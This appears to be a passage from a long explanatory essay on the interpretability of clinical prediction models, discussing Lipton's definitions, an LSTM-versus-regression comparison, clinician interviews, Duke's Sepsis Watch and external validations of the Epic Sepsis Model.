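Text explanations often come from a second model. One team trained one model to choose actions in a game and another to describe the first model's strategy, using explanations from human players. The second model learned to sound like those players, so its explanations could be plausible without being faithful to what the first model depended on.

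Visualization turns a network's internal numbers into a picture. A common method draws each case as a dot on a flat map, placing cases with similar internal numbers close together as far as possible. People then look for meaningful clusters.

Local explanations describe what a model's prediction depends on for cases close to a given one. A saliency map shows which inputs would change the output most if they changed slightly. Another method fits a small linear model to the large model's predictions for nearby cases. Lipton cautions that changing a single pixel of an image can produce a very different saliency map. Likewise, an explanation of a patient's risk might be wrong an hour later.

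To explain a prediction by example, researchers look up the training cases whose representations inside the model are closest to the new patient's. Lipton notes that doctors likewise often cite case studies to support a planned treatment.

All four leave the original model unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy. But Lipton warns that developers who adjust explanations until users are satisfied may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are convincing but misleading. He compares these to the explanations of university admissions officers who attribute a decision to an applicant's "leadership" when the real reason is race or sex. He also doubts that transparency is always worth having. Simple models may win doctors' trust quickly but delay improvements in care, and the demand for simplicity may only reflect an institution's prejudice against new methods.

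### A regression with 1,040 inputs and an LSTM with 13 variables

Lipton argues that whether linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, as people often claim, depends on the sense of the word. He had a medical example from his own work. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) again used the 10,401 stays in Los Angeles and the same 128 diagnoses, but with better features for the simpler models.

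Their best logistic regression had 1,040 engineered features. For each of the 13 variables, the researchers calculated 12 summaries of the measurements, such as the maximum, median and slope, and eight summaries of when staff had taken them, such as the share of hours without a measurement. They calculated all 20 summaries for the whole stay, its first 12 hours, its last 12 hours and the time in between, which makes 4 × 20 × 13 = 1,040.

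The LSTM had the same number of cells as before. Each hour, it received the 13 variables, each with a missingness indicator that recorded only whether staff had taken the measurement.

| | Logistic regression, 1,040 engineered features | LSTM, 13 variables with missingness indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | No: 1,040 multiplications per diagnosis, plus the work of computing the features | No: about 210,000 multiplications for every hour of the stay |
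| Decomposability of inputs | Mixed: highest heart rate is clear, but many other features are obscure | Mostly yes: hourly readings, adjusted and rescaled |
| Decomposability of parameters | Weak: one weight per feature, but the features overlap | No |
| Decomposability of calculations | Yes: a weighted sum turned into a probability | No: gates and hidden states |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes: a unique solution | No guarantee |
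| Post hoc explanation | Possible, in terms of the engineered features | Possible, in terms of the hourly readings |
| Micro AUC | 0.847 | 0.873 |

Neither model is simulatable at the bedside. Someone who did one multiplication every ten seconds would need about three hours to finish the regression's sum for one diagnosis, and more than a year and a half without a break to work through the LSTM's calculations for a 24-hour stay. An auditor could still realistically check the regression's arithmetic for a few patients.

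Feature engineering made some of the regression's inputs hard to interpret. One of the eight timing summaries is the standard deviation of the missingness indicator. If staff measure glucose in a fraction $p$ of the hours, this equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.4 whether $p$ is 20% or 80%. By itself, the feature doesn't show whether staff tested a child rarely or often. Other features, such as the slope of heart rate over the first 12 hours, would be clear to any clinician.

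The weights are harder to interpret than they look because the features overlap. Among the 12 summaries are a variable's first reading, its last reading and the difference between the two. Since the difference is just the last reading minus the first, one can add any number $c$ to the weight on the difference, add $c$ to the weight on the first reading and subtract $c$ from the weight on the last, and every prediction will stay the same:

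$$c\,(\text{last} - \text{first}) + c \cdot \text{first} - c \cdot \text{last} = 0$$

The data can't show which of these combinations is right. Training gives a unique answer only because the researchers added a penalty on large weights. Nor can a weight be read in the usual way, as the effect of raising one input while holding the others fixed, because a child's last glucose reading can't rise while the first reading and the difference between them both stay the same. So the regression has algorithmic transparency, but much less decomposability than its simple form suggests.

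The example supports Lipton up to this point, but he also says that the choice between linear and deep models is often a trade-off between algorithmic transparency and decomposability, because deep networks work on raw or lightly processed data whose meaning is clear. This doesn't follow from his own definition, because decomposability covers parameters and calculations as well as inputs, and the LSTM has about 227,000 weights and constants with no clinical meaning.

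The missingness indicators illustrate the difference. Suppose a regression takes in each variable $x_i$ and its indicator $m_i$. When a value is missing, the researchers set $x_i$ to 0 and $m_i$ to 1. The regression computes

$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_i \theta_i m_i$$

so the missing value contributes $\theta_i$. A reading of $\theta_i / w_i$ would have contributed exactly the same amount. In effect the regression replaces every missing heart rate with one fixed value, which a clinician could work out and dispute. An LSTM can use the same indicator differently for each child. As Lipton and colleagues suggest, it might infer that one patient's heart rate is missing because the patient went for a walk, and that another's is missing because of an emergency. This flexibility may well help it predict better, but it also means that nobody can state what the indicator contributes in general. The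 input is easy to understand and its use is not.

Heavy feature engineering therefore makes the regression less decomposable without making the LSTM any more so. The LSTM has a limited advantage because post hoc explanations of its predictions can refer to heart rate at 3 a.m. instead of an obscure statistic, but this helps only if the explanations are faithful to the model.

The three researchers also asked how to weigh complex features against complex models. They suggested that a linear model may lose its main attraction if it predicts well only with features that people struggle to understand. In their experiments, logistic regression on 936 lightly processed inputs, including indicators, reached a micro AUC of 0.824 at best. Engineered features raised this to 0.847. A feedforward network using the same 1,040 features reached 0.867, closing about three quarters of the gap between that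 regression and the LSTM. Most of the LSTM's lead over the regression therefore seems to come from letting inputs interact, which a feedforward network can also do with engineered features.

A gain of 0.026 in micro AUC is also modest in practice. On a shortlist of the ten most likely diagnoses, the regression would have listed about 1.17 correct ones per child and the LSTM about 1.22, or one more correct diagnosis for every 20 children. A hospital might reasonably give that up for a model it could read, although it would gain little readability from this particular regression.

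The comparison omits a more attractive alternative, a regression on perhaps 20 carefully chosen features, which might be transparent in all three senses. Doctors already use severity scores that are simulatable and decomposable, such as SOFA, which a nurse can add up by hand. Lipton argues convincingly that being linear doesn't make a model transparent, but he doesn't show that transparent models are unavailable.

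### Faults on both sides

In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) criticizes both supporters and opponents of interpretability research. The title comes from an imaginary researcher who says that doctors will never accept a diagnosis just because a neural network produced it. Lipton considers this discomfort well founded, but he asks what exactly doctors won't accept, what they would like instead, and whether any model could provide it. For example, if people required a lending system to understand what a loan is, no explanation technique could make the kind of model that lenders use meet that requirement.

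Lipton complains that supporters of interpretability, whom he calls the interpreters, offer solutions before stating a problem. They propose a method, call it interpretable and sometimes offer an attractive picture as the only proof. They also blame neural networks for weaknesses that other models share. Linear models can't tell an essential correlation from a spurious one either, as the asthma case showed.

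Lipton rejects the detractors' argument that we have no reason to demand more of machines than of people, whose minds are also opaque but whom we trust with decisions. He thinks it offends common sense, because people constantly ask each other for reasons, even people who claim that humans can't explain themselves. Everyone at the conference he was addressing could say why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected it to lead to a trip to California. People sometimes lie or leave things out, but their explanations draw on a wide knowledge of how the world works.

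Both camps go wrong because they don't say what they mean by "interpretable". A linear model is interpretable in the sense that it is simple. But reasons in words can be drawn from it only with a post hoc method, and it doesn't show which facts about the world its predictions depend on. Human decision-makers are nearly the opposite. An intensive care doctor could not write down the weights behind a judgment, but she could explain why a very high potassium level is dangerous and what result would change her mind.

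Lipton proposed asking doctors what they wanted. He wrote that machine learning researchers talked endlessly about what doctors would accept, but that few had bothered to ask them.

### What ten clinicians asked for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed six clinicians from intensive care and four from emergency medicine at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They asked the ICU clinicians to imagine a model that updated a patient's risk of cardiac arrest every few minutes and raised an alarm for a patient the clinicians had not been worried about.

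They wanted to know which variables had driven the alarm, both for this patient and for patients in general, so that they could compare them with their own reasoning. They also wanted to know what change in the patient's condition had led to the prediction, and how certain the prediction was. They didn't expect perfect accuracy, and they would accept a less accurate model if they knew why it made errors. Most of this falls under informativeness in Lipton's scheme. One senior ICU doctor wanted the equation and its weights, but only if they weren't too detailed to be helpful.

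Lipton cited doctors' fondness for case studies as a precedent for explaining a prediction by showing similar past patients. The clinicians interviewed thought such examples might help with a difficult diagnosis, but had little use for them in an emergency, when they had minutes to act.

Tonekaboni and colleagues used the answers to derive three criteria for judging an explanation. It should suit the task, so it should not highlight a patient's age if age would not change what staff do. It should help staff decide what to do next, such as order a test. And it should be consistent, changing when the prediction changes but not when developers alter an irrelevant detail of the model's design.

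These interviews partly answer Lipton's objection. Clinicians can say what they need specifically enough to guide a designer, without first defining "interpretable". But the researchers chose ten people who already knew about such tools, and the alarm was hypothetical. The interviews also record only what clinicians think would help them. A doctor may ask for a list of the variables behind an alarm and then make worse decisions after seeing it.

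### Krishnan's stronger claim

In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) agrees with Lipton that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. She adds that without one, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, captures interpretability. Lipton asks people to choose a meaning, but Krishnan advises them to talk about their goals instead. She argues that people usually want interpretability in order to do something else, such as justify a decision or avoid discrimination, and that there may be other ways to do it. People overlook these alternatives when they treat interpretability as the problem itself rather than as one possible solution.

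One of her arguments distinguishes causes from reasons. Pedeferri (2021) quotes her comparison with someone who is asked to justify an answer and responds by describing how their neurons are firing. The description might be complete and correct without justifying the answer. Similarly, a full trace of the LSTM's gates would not give a family any reason to agree to withdraw treatment.

Krishnan's advice works well for goals that people can state and check. A hospital that fears its model underestimates risk for Black patients can compare predictions with outcomes in that group, without examining the model's weights. The advice works less well when nobody knows what to look for. The pneumonia researchers also had a clear goal, but they suspected a problem with asthma only after they saw it in a readable rule. Krishnan acknowledges that her paper does not make "a decisive case for the abandonment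 of the concepts".

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reply to both Lipton and Krishnan. They accept that other solutions may exist but deny that this is a reason to stop defining the term. They attribute the confusion to mixing up explanation, understanding and interpretation. A network's prediction follows by arithmetic from its equations, its weights and the patient's data, and they argue that this deduction already explains the prediction. A complex explanation is harder to understand but is still an explanation. They define interpreting as turning one explanation into another that people can understand better, for example one that covers only one patient or approximates the original.

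This explains how Deep Patient's builders could have every number in their model and still say they did not know how it worked. They had an explanation that nobody could understand. But it also raises Lipton's question in another form, because Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that understanding depends on the person. An explanation may satisfy an engineer and baffle a radiologist, so anyone who calls a model interpretable must still say who can understand it.

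### From definitions to tests

The word "interpretable" can be useful without having a single definition. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) compare it to health, which doctors can't reduce to one measurement, though they can find a fracture with an X-ray and an irregular heartbeat with a monitor. They argue that researchers should likewise treat explanation methods as diagnostic tools, each suited to a narrow purpose. Lipton could accept this view, because he asked only that people say which meaning they intended and show that the model or method satisfied it.

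According to Peng's *When do we need interpretability?* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had already complained about how researchers tested claims of interpretability. They said researchers often assumed that a useful system must somehow be interpretable, or declared a whole class of models interpretable from the start.

Chen and colleagues propose that researchers and users begin by agreeing on a specific problem. For a system that recognizes objects in photographs, "debugging" is too vague, but people can test whether the system detects tennis rackets by looking for tennis players. The team then checks whether ordinary statistics would be enough, picks an explanation method that might reveal the fault, and tests whether it does. An ICU team could do the same with the priest's visit by building a model known to rely on that record and checking whether the method reveals that reliance.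 Like Krishnan's advice, this procedure requires someone to suspect the fault first.

In another group of replies, each profession sets its own standard. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the patients it was trained on, or to help clinicians and machines decide well together. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) acknowledges that no universal definition exists and proposes that experts in a field list the constraints a model must satisfy. In intensive care, one constraint might be that predicted risk never falls as lactate rises. A hospital could check whether a model meets this constraint, but the experts would have to be right about how lactate relates to risk.

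Some researchers still want a general definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) offers a formal one and treats interpretability as a well-posed problem, but acknowledges that its definition is not universal. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) ties interpretability mainly to a model's form, but adds that full understanding also depends on whether outsiders can query the model, see its code and parameters, read how it was trained, and retrain it. These conditions matter to hospitals that buy software, because they can't read even a ten-input regression if the vendor keeps its weights secret.

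*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) restates the complaint in practical terms and proposes judging interpretability research by whether it leads people to make useful decisions they would not otherwise have made. Researchers should name a goal and an audience, propose a concrete action, then carry it out and measure the effect. Many fall short. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to the subject, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. The asthma rule would meet the standard because it changed which model the pneumonia team was willing to use. Orgad and colleagues also state that clinicians need to know which features support a diagnosis. The Toronto interviews support this, but to meet the paper's standard, someone still has to show that clinicians make better decisions with this information.

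Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who studies and defends interpretability, partly supports the view that testing matters more. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) writes that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of deploying a model, he would invest in interpretability for the long term but for now rely mainly on large teams trying to make the model fail.

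## The case for trusting tested performance instead of explanations

Potts's advice to rely mainly on hard testing resembles the way medicine already judges drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London argues from such cases that trust in a medical model should depend on its results, whether or not anyone can explain them.

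### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London agrees that some experts should be able to explain their decisions. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will hold because engineers understand nearly everything that affects it. Doctors know much less about the body, and treatments with convincing explanations have harmed people. Surgeons long favored radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those taking the supplements were developing more cancer and dying more often than the control group.

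London argues that doctors' judgment is opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses relies on associations that colleagues can't inspect, and an equally qualified doctor might decide differently. Researchers can at least measure a model's accuracy and improve it.

London argues that the pneumonia models in the asthma case correctly estimated the risk of dying under usual care, and that the danger came from using that estimate to answer a different question, namely who needed the care. He therefore wants regulators to limit each model to specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test the model on several sets of data to find where it stops working. They would then compare it with usual care in a prospective trial that measures outcomes important to patients, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

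Few of the ICU models described so far come close to this standard. An AUC calculated from old records is more like a promising laboratory result than the result of a drug trial, and London himself notes that half of the drugs that reach the final phase of trials fail there.

He is less convincing when he says that even a simple system would have learned how dangerous asthma is without intensive care if it had been given fuller records of treatment. If hospitals send nearly all asthmatics with pneumonia to the ICU, even detailed records will include very few who went without intensive care.

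### Explanations that give a false sense of understanding

Some supporters of testing also think explanations can do harm. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, both on patients like those in the training data and on patients from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations.

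*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) argues against this view but summarizes the reasoning behind it. An explanation may help people study a model's general behavior, but a clinician with one patient often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition. For example, a doctor may recognize the kidney in the highlighted area of a scan, but the model may have responded to something else in the same place. Ghassemi still considers explanations useful for auditing a model for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks.

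Many post hoc methods train a second, simpler algorithm to imitate the black box's predictions. The simpler algorithm can't match the black box in every case, because if it did, the hospital could use it instead. So its explanation may not reflect how the black box made the prediction. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, call the result "ersatz understanding". A doctor given a neat explanation may feel more confident without understanding the model any better, and someone investigating an error may look for the cause in the wrong place.

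As alternatives to explanations, Babic and colleagues suggest that regulators demand well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and that users be able to change a model's inputs and see how the output changes. Changing the inputs helps only with faults that the doctor already suspects.

Babic and colleagues' argument does not apply to models that people can read directly. A nurse who adds up a SOFA score needs no second algorithm to explain it. Babic and colleagues prefer transparent models, even if they are somewhat less accurate, when predictions determine who gets a scarce resource such as a dialysis machine. By the same reasoning, a hospital that rationed ventilators by predicted mortality would need a transparent model. They also accept that complex models may be little more accurate when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful, which is truer of charted vital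 signs and blood tests than of scans.

### Reliability as a reason for belief

This position draws on reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply a version called computational reliabilism to medicine. In their example, staff are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose calculated by a black box because the system gives trustworthy results most of the time.

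Durán and Jongsma describe four kinds of evidence that a system is reliable. Developers can compare its outputs with known solutions and experimental data. They can also check that a result does not depend on an arbitrary feature of the model. The third kind is the history of successful and failed implementations, and the fourth is expert judgment, which Durán and Jongsma consider especially important in medicine.

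Durán and Jongsma add that explaining a black box with another algorithm does not solve the problem of trust, since the doctor then needs a reason to trust the second algorithm. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations but, like Babic and colleagues' argument, it does not apply to transparent models. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent, because they say their account does not require transparency but elsewhere call transparency necessary for reliability.

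Being right "most of the time" is a better standard for a dose calculator than for an alarm. A sepsis alarm may be worth having even if four out of five patients who trigger it don't have sepsis, as long as doctors take it to mean a one-in-five chance. How reliable it has to be depends on what doctors would have noticed without it and on the consequences of a false alarm, so the threshold can't be derived from a general theory of justified belief.

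Durán and Jongsma also think that doctors need more than a trustworthy prediction to decide what to do. If a reliable model predicts that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, one doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the prediction and put the baby's safety first. An explanation of the model would not replace the clinical judgment and discussion of values needed to choose between these options.

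### How Duke introduced Sepsis Watch

Duke University's hospital openly used a black box model, Sepsis Watch, and tried to earn trust in ways other than explaining its predictions. The tool looks for sepsis, an abnormal response to infection that can cause organ failure. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2020), who were part of the team that developed and evaluated it, describe the project in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. At Duke, about one in five admitted patients developed sepsis, and about one in ten of those died in the hospital. An earlier warning system had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and staff canceled 86% of its notifications.

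Sepsis Watch combines a recurrent network with a statistical method that handles irregularly timed measurements. Every hour, it scores each adult's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within four hours. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors emergency department patients on an iPad and phones the physician about anyone whose score exceeds 60%. If the physician decides to treat the patient for sepsis, the nurse tracks the treatment until it is complete, because Duke's clinicians thought that most failures came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses. Only 20% of patients above the threshold had sepsis, so the score overstated their risk.

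The team did not try to explain the scores. Doctors have no single agreed definition of sepsis, experts who review the same cases often disagree, and the recommended treatment is the same whatever the cause. This made it hard to say what a correct explanation would be.

The developers compared the model with other methods on Duke's own records. It reached an AUC of 0.88 on patients kept out of training and 0.94 on emergency visits from a later six-month period. Before launch, they ran it silently for three months while four clinicians who had helped design it tried it out. They also registered a clinical trial in advance, set targets, and discussed turning the system off if it missed them. An outside board monitored safety.

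Staff also received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet that resembled a drug label. It listed the model's purpose, test results and limits, and stated that the model was not interpretable and did not explain its high scores. It warned against using the model in the ICU without further evaluation, because the developers had not trained or tested it on patients there.

Physicians still received explanations, but from nurses. Although the designers had not planned it, the nurses began opening a patient's record before phoning, so that they could describe the whole clinical picture and answer the physician's questions. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs don't need explanations but clinical decisions do, and that connecting the two takes a lot of work. Duke could use the score without an explanation of it partly because a nurse found reasons in the patient's chart.

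This arrangement may not work for models that predict death. A physician can check a sepsis warning within hours by examining the patient and ordering tests, but a family deciding whether to continue life support has no comparable way to check a forecast that the patient will die.

The evidence for Duke's approach is also limited. An independently funded anthropologist took part, and the researchers conducted 27 interviews and observed for more than 30 hours. They found that staff may have trusted the model too much at first but adjusted over time. According to the fact sheet, the new workflow improved compliance with recommended treatment, but the paper does not report whether fewer patients died.

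### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals adopted another sepsis model with much less scrutiny. Epic Systems sells the record software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems use. In 2018, it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals later used. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

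University of Michigan researchers checked these figures in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). They analyzed 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalizations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, excluding scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

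With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709. Since 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients, so there was one potentially useful warning for every 38 patients flagged.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. The word "validated" therefore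 needs the same care that Lipton asked for with "interpretable", because it means little unless someone says which outcome the testers counted and when the model had to predict it.

Both sides can cite this case. The Michigan researchers found the failure by comparing predictions with outcomes, without needing to understand the model's calculations, as supporters of testing would expect. The first version was a logistic regression, so deep learning was not to blame. But the model was proprietary, and outsiders could not freely inspect it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. A clinician who had seen the list of inputs could have pointed this out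 before any hospital used the model, whereas the Michigan results appeared three years after its release.

### What happened to the model

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan had paused the alerts in April 2020, before its researchers published those results and a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, an example of distribution shift. But accurate alerts can also overwhelm staff when many patients are very ill, and more than a quarter of the patients hospitalized in the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care.

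Tests elsewhere gave widely varying results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when Michigan researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment.

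Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes its design. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems while the old version ran silently alongside it.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Logistic regression | Sum of many decision trees |
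| Fitted to each hospital's records | No | Yes |
| Definition of sepsis in training | Billing codes | Clinical criteria |
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, with alerts set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is harder to interpret but predicts better, which supports the argument for relying on testing. But Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the local fitting at the same time, so the comparison can't show that the added complexity helped.

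The results also show why one hospital's test can't replace another's. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia would have had to set it at 37. The AUCs exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Alerts would still have been a burden, since staff would have had to handle between 21 and 35 for each case that developed within the next 12 hours.

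Testing a model that is already in use is also difficult because its alerts can affect the outcomes used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to do both could therefore help the patient meet the definition, making the alert appear correct. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they found that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels.

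By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the first. Wong and colleagues also note that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without first testing them on their own patients. Validation can catch a bad model, but it helps only if someone does it and hospitals act on the results.

### Evidence about patients' outcomes

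A model can rank patients well without helping any of them. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure the effect on deaths. They cite a 2022 randomized trial of a sepsis warning system for emergency doctors and pharmacists, but its aim was to give antibiotics sooner, which is only a step towards better survival.

The evidence is more encouraging for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a prospective study at several hospitals that found fewer deaths from sepsis, shorter organ failure and faster antibiotics. But the hospitals did not randomly assign patients to care with or without TREWS, so other differences between the patients may account for part of the benefit.

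The same commentary contrasts TREWS with the Epic model, whose alerts staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the time in 2023. It gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS. The two systems also differed in training data, definition of the target, setting and support. The commentary does not list explanations among these differences. To find out whether explanations contribute anything, researchers would have to give some clinicians a model with explanations and others the same model without them.

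### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Unlike aspirin's effect, a model's accuracy depends on conditions that people keep changing. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that correctly learns to expect more serious cancers in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may overestimate how serious local patients' cancers are, and some of them may have unnecessary surgery. Doctors would struggle to notice, because a patient who recovers after an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomized trials can reveal such overtreatment, and that the evidence Durán and Jongsma ask for would miss it.

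The contrast with drugs is slightly overstated, since antibiotics also stop working as bacteria become resistant. London's answer would be to keep testing, as he already recommends. But routine checks on past predictions might not reveal overtreatment, and a new trial could take so long that the hospital changes its practice or software before the trial ends.

Trial results are also averages, which can hide harm to a small group. In an invented example, a hospital network lets a model decide which of 10,000 pneumonia patients go to intensive care. Among the 9,500 without asthma, the death rate falls from 5% to 4%, so 380 die instead of 475. Among the 500 with asthma, it rises from 4% to 10%, so 50 die instead of 20. Overall, 65 fewer patients die, so the trial looks like a success. To find the harm, the researchers would have to think of analyzing the patients with asthma separately.

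Cinà and colleagues defend explanations because trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors later treat. Explanations could help researchers reject clinically implausible models before a trial begins. In the pneumonia project, for example, a trial could have exposed the asthma error only by putting patients at risk.

They also question whether medicine's use of poorly understood drugs is a good precedent. Hospitals allow only specialists to operate X-ray machines, partly because users need to know how the machines can fail. And doctors' willingness to prescribe a drug that nobody understands doesn't mean they should be content not to understand it. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace testing, but they see no need to choose between the two. After reviewing seven criticisms of explanation methods, they find no decisive argument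 to stop looking for better ones.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, go further and defend existing methods. They argue that an explanation can give doctors a better practical understanding of how a model behaves and help them justify their decisions, even if it doesn't reproduce the model's exact reasoning. Experiments are needed to establish whether doctors make better decisions with such explanations.

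Cinà and colleagues reply to Ghassemi and colleagues with an argument more specific to health records. A doctor can interpret a glucose reading but not a single pixel in a scan. If an explanation lists glucose and body mass index as the main reasons for a prediction, Cinà and colleagues think a clinician may be able to judge whether the prediction is sensible. A doctor might also distrust a prediction if the explanation shows a worrying laboratory result as harmless. These checks would be a real advantage over a bare score, but only if the explanation is faithful, because otherwise the doctor would be checking reasons the model didn't use.

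## Do the models read the illness or the care?

A glucose result in a hospital record shows how much sugar was in the blood, and also that somebody decided to measure it. An explanation that lists glucose among the reasons for a prediction doesn't show which of these the model used. If it mainly used the decision to measure, the prediction partly repeats a concern that the staff already had. Several groups of researchers have tested whether this happens.

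### How a worry becomes data

A nurse notices that a patient looks gray, and a doctor orders a lactate test. Nobody charts the patient's color, but the order enters the record with its time. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients in an ICU die, and that doctors order an extra lactate test for 6 of those 10 and for 18 of the 90 survivors. A patient with an order then has a 6 in 24 risk of death, or 25%, before the laboratory reports a result. A model trained on these records will learn to predict a higher risk for patients with an order.

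Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 common laboratory tests in the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests, whether the test was ordered, regardless of its result, was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. An order was usually associated with lower survival, but for 22 tests it was associated with higher survival. These included cholesterol tests, which doctors tend to order at routine checkups.

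The researchers then compared two simple models for each test, one using the result and the other using the hour and day of the order and the time since the previous test of the same kind. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either improved on age, sex and race. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. survived three years, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with a high count at that hour. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night.

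These models were deliberately crude, and most of the patients were not in intensive care. ICU staff test patients around the clock, so a test ordered at 4 a.m. is less unusual there and the hour probably matters less. How often staff repeat a test may still show how worried they are.

### Predicting from the gaps alone

Lipton and colleagues used data from 10,401 children's stays to test how much a network could learn from such patterns. They removed the measurements and kept only the missingness indicators. The input could show, for example, that staff had measured a child's glucose in the tenth hour of the record, but not the reading. The task was again to identify 128 diagnoses, and the table gives each model's micro AUC.

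| Model | Measurements only | Indicators only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, engineered features | 0.840 | 0.819 | 0.847 |
| Feedforward network, engineered features | 0.860 | 0.837 | 0.867 |
| LSTM, hourly series | 0.866 | 0.841 | 0.873 |

With indicators alone, the LSTM did about as well as logistic regression with 624 features computed from the measurements themselves. Ranking the diagnoses by frequency gives 0.713, and the LSTM with indicators alone achieved four fifths of the full LSTM's improvement over that baseline.

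Lipton and colleagues also reported results for each diagnosis, this time filling gaps in the measurements with the last reading. For end-stage renal disease, the LSTM had an AUC of 0.904 with indicators alone and 0.855 with measurements alone. The paper doesn't explain why. One possibility is that children on dialysis produce little urine for nurses to chart. The missing urine readings would then reflect the disease as much as anyone's decision about what to measure.

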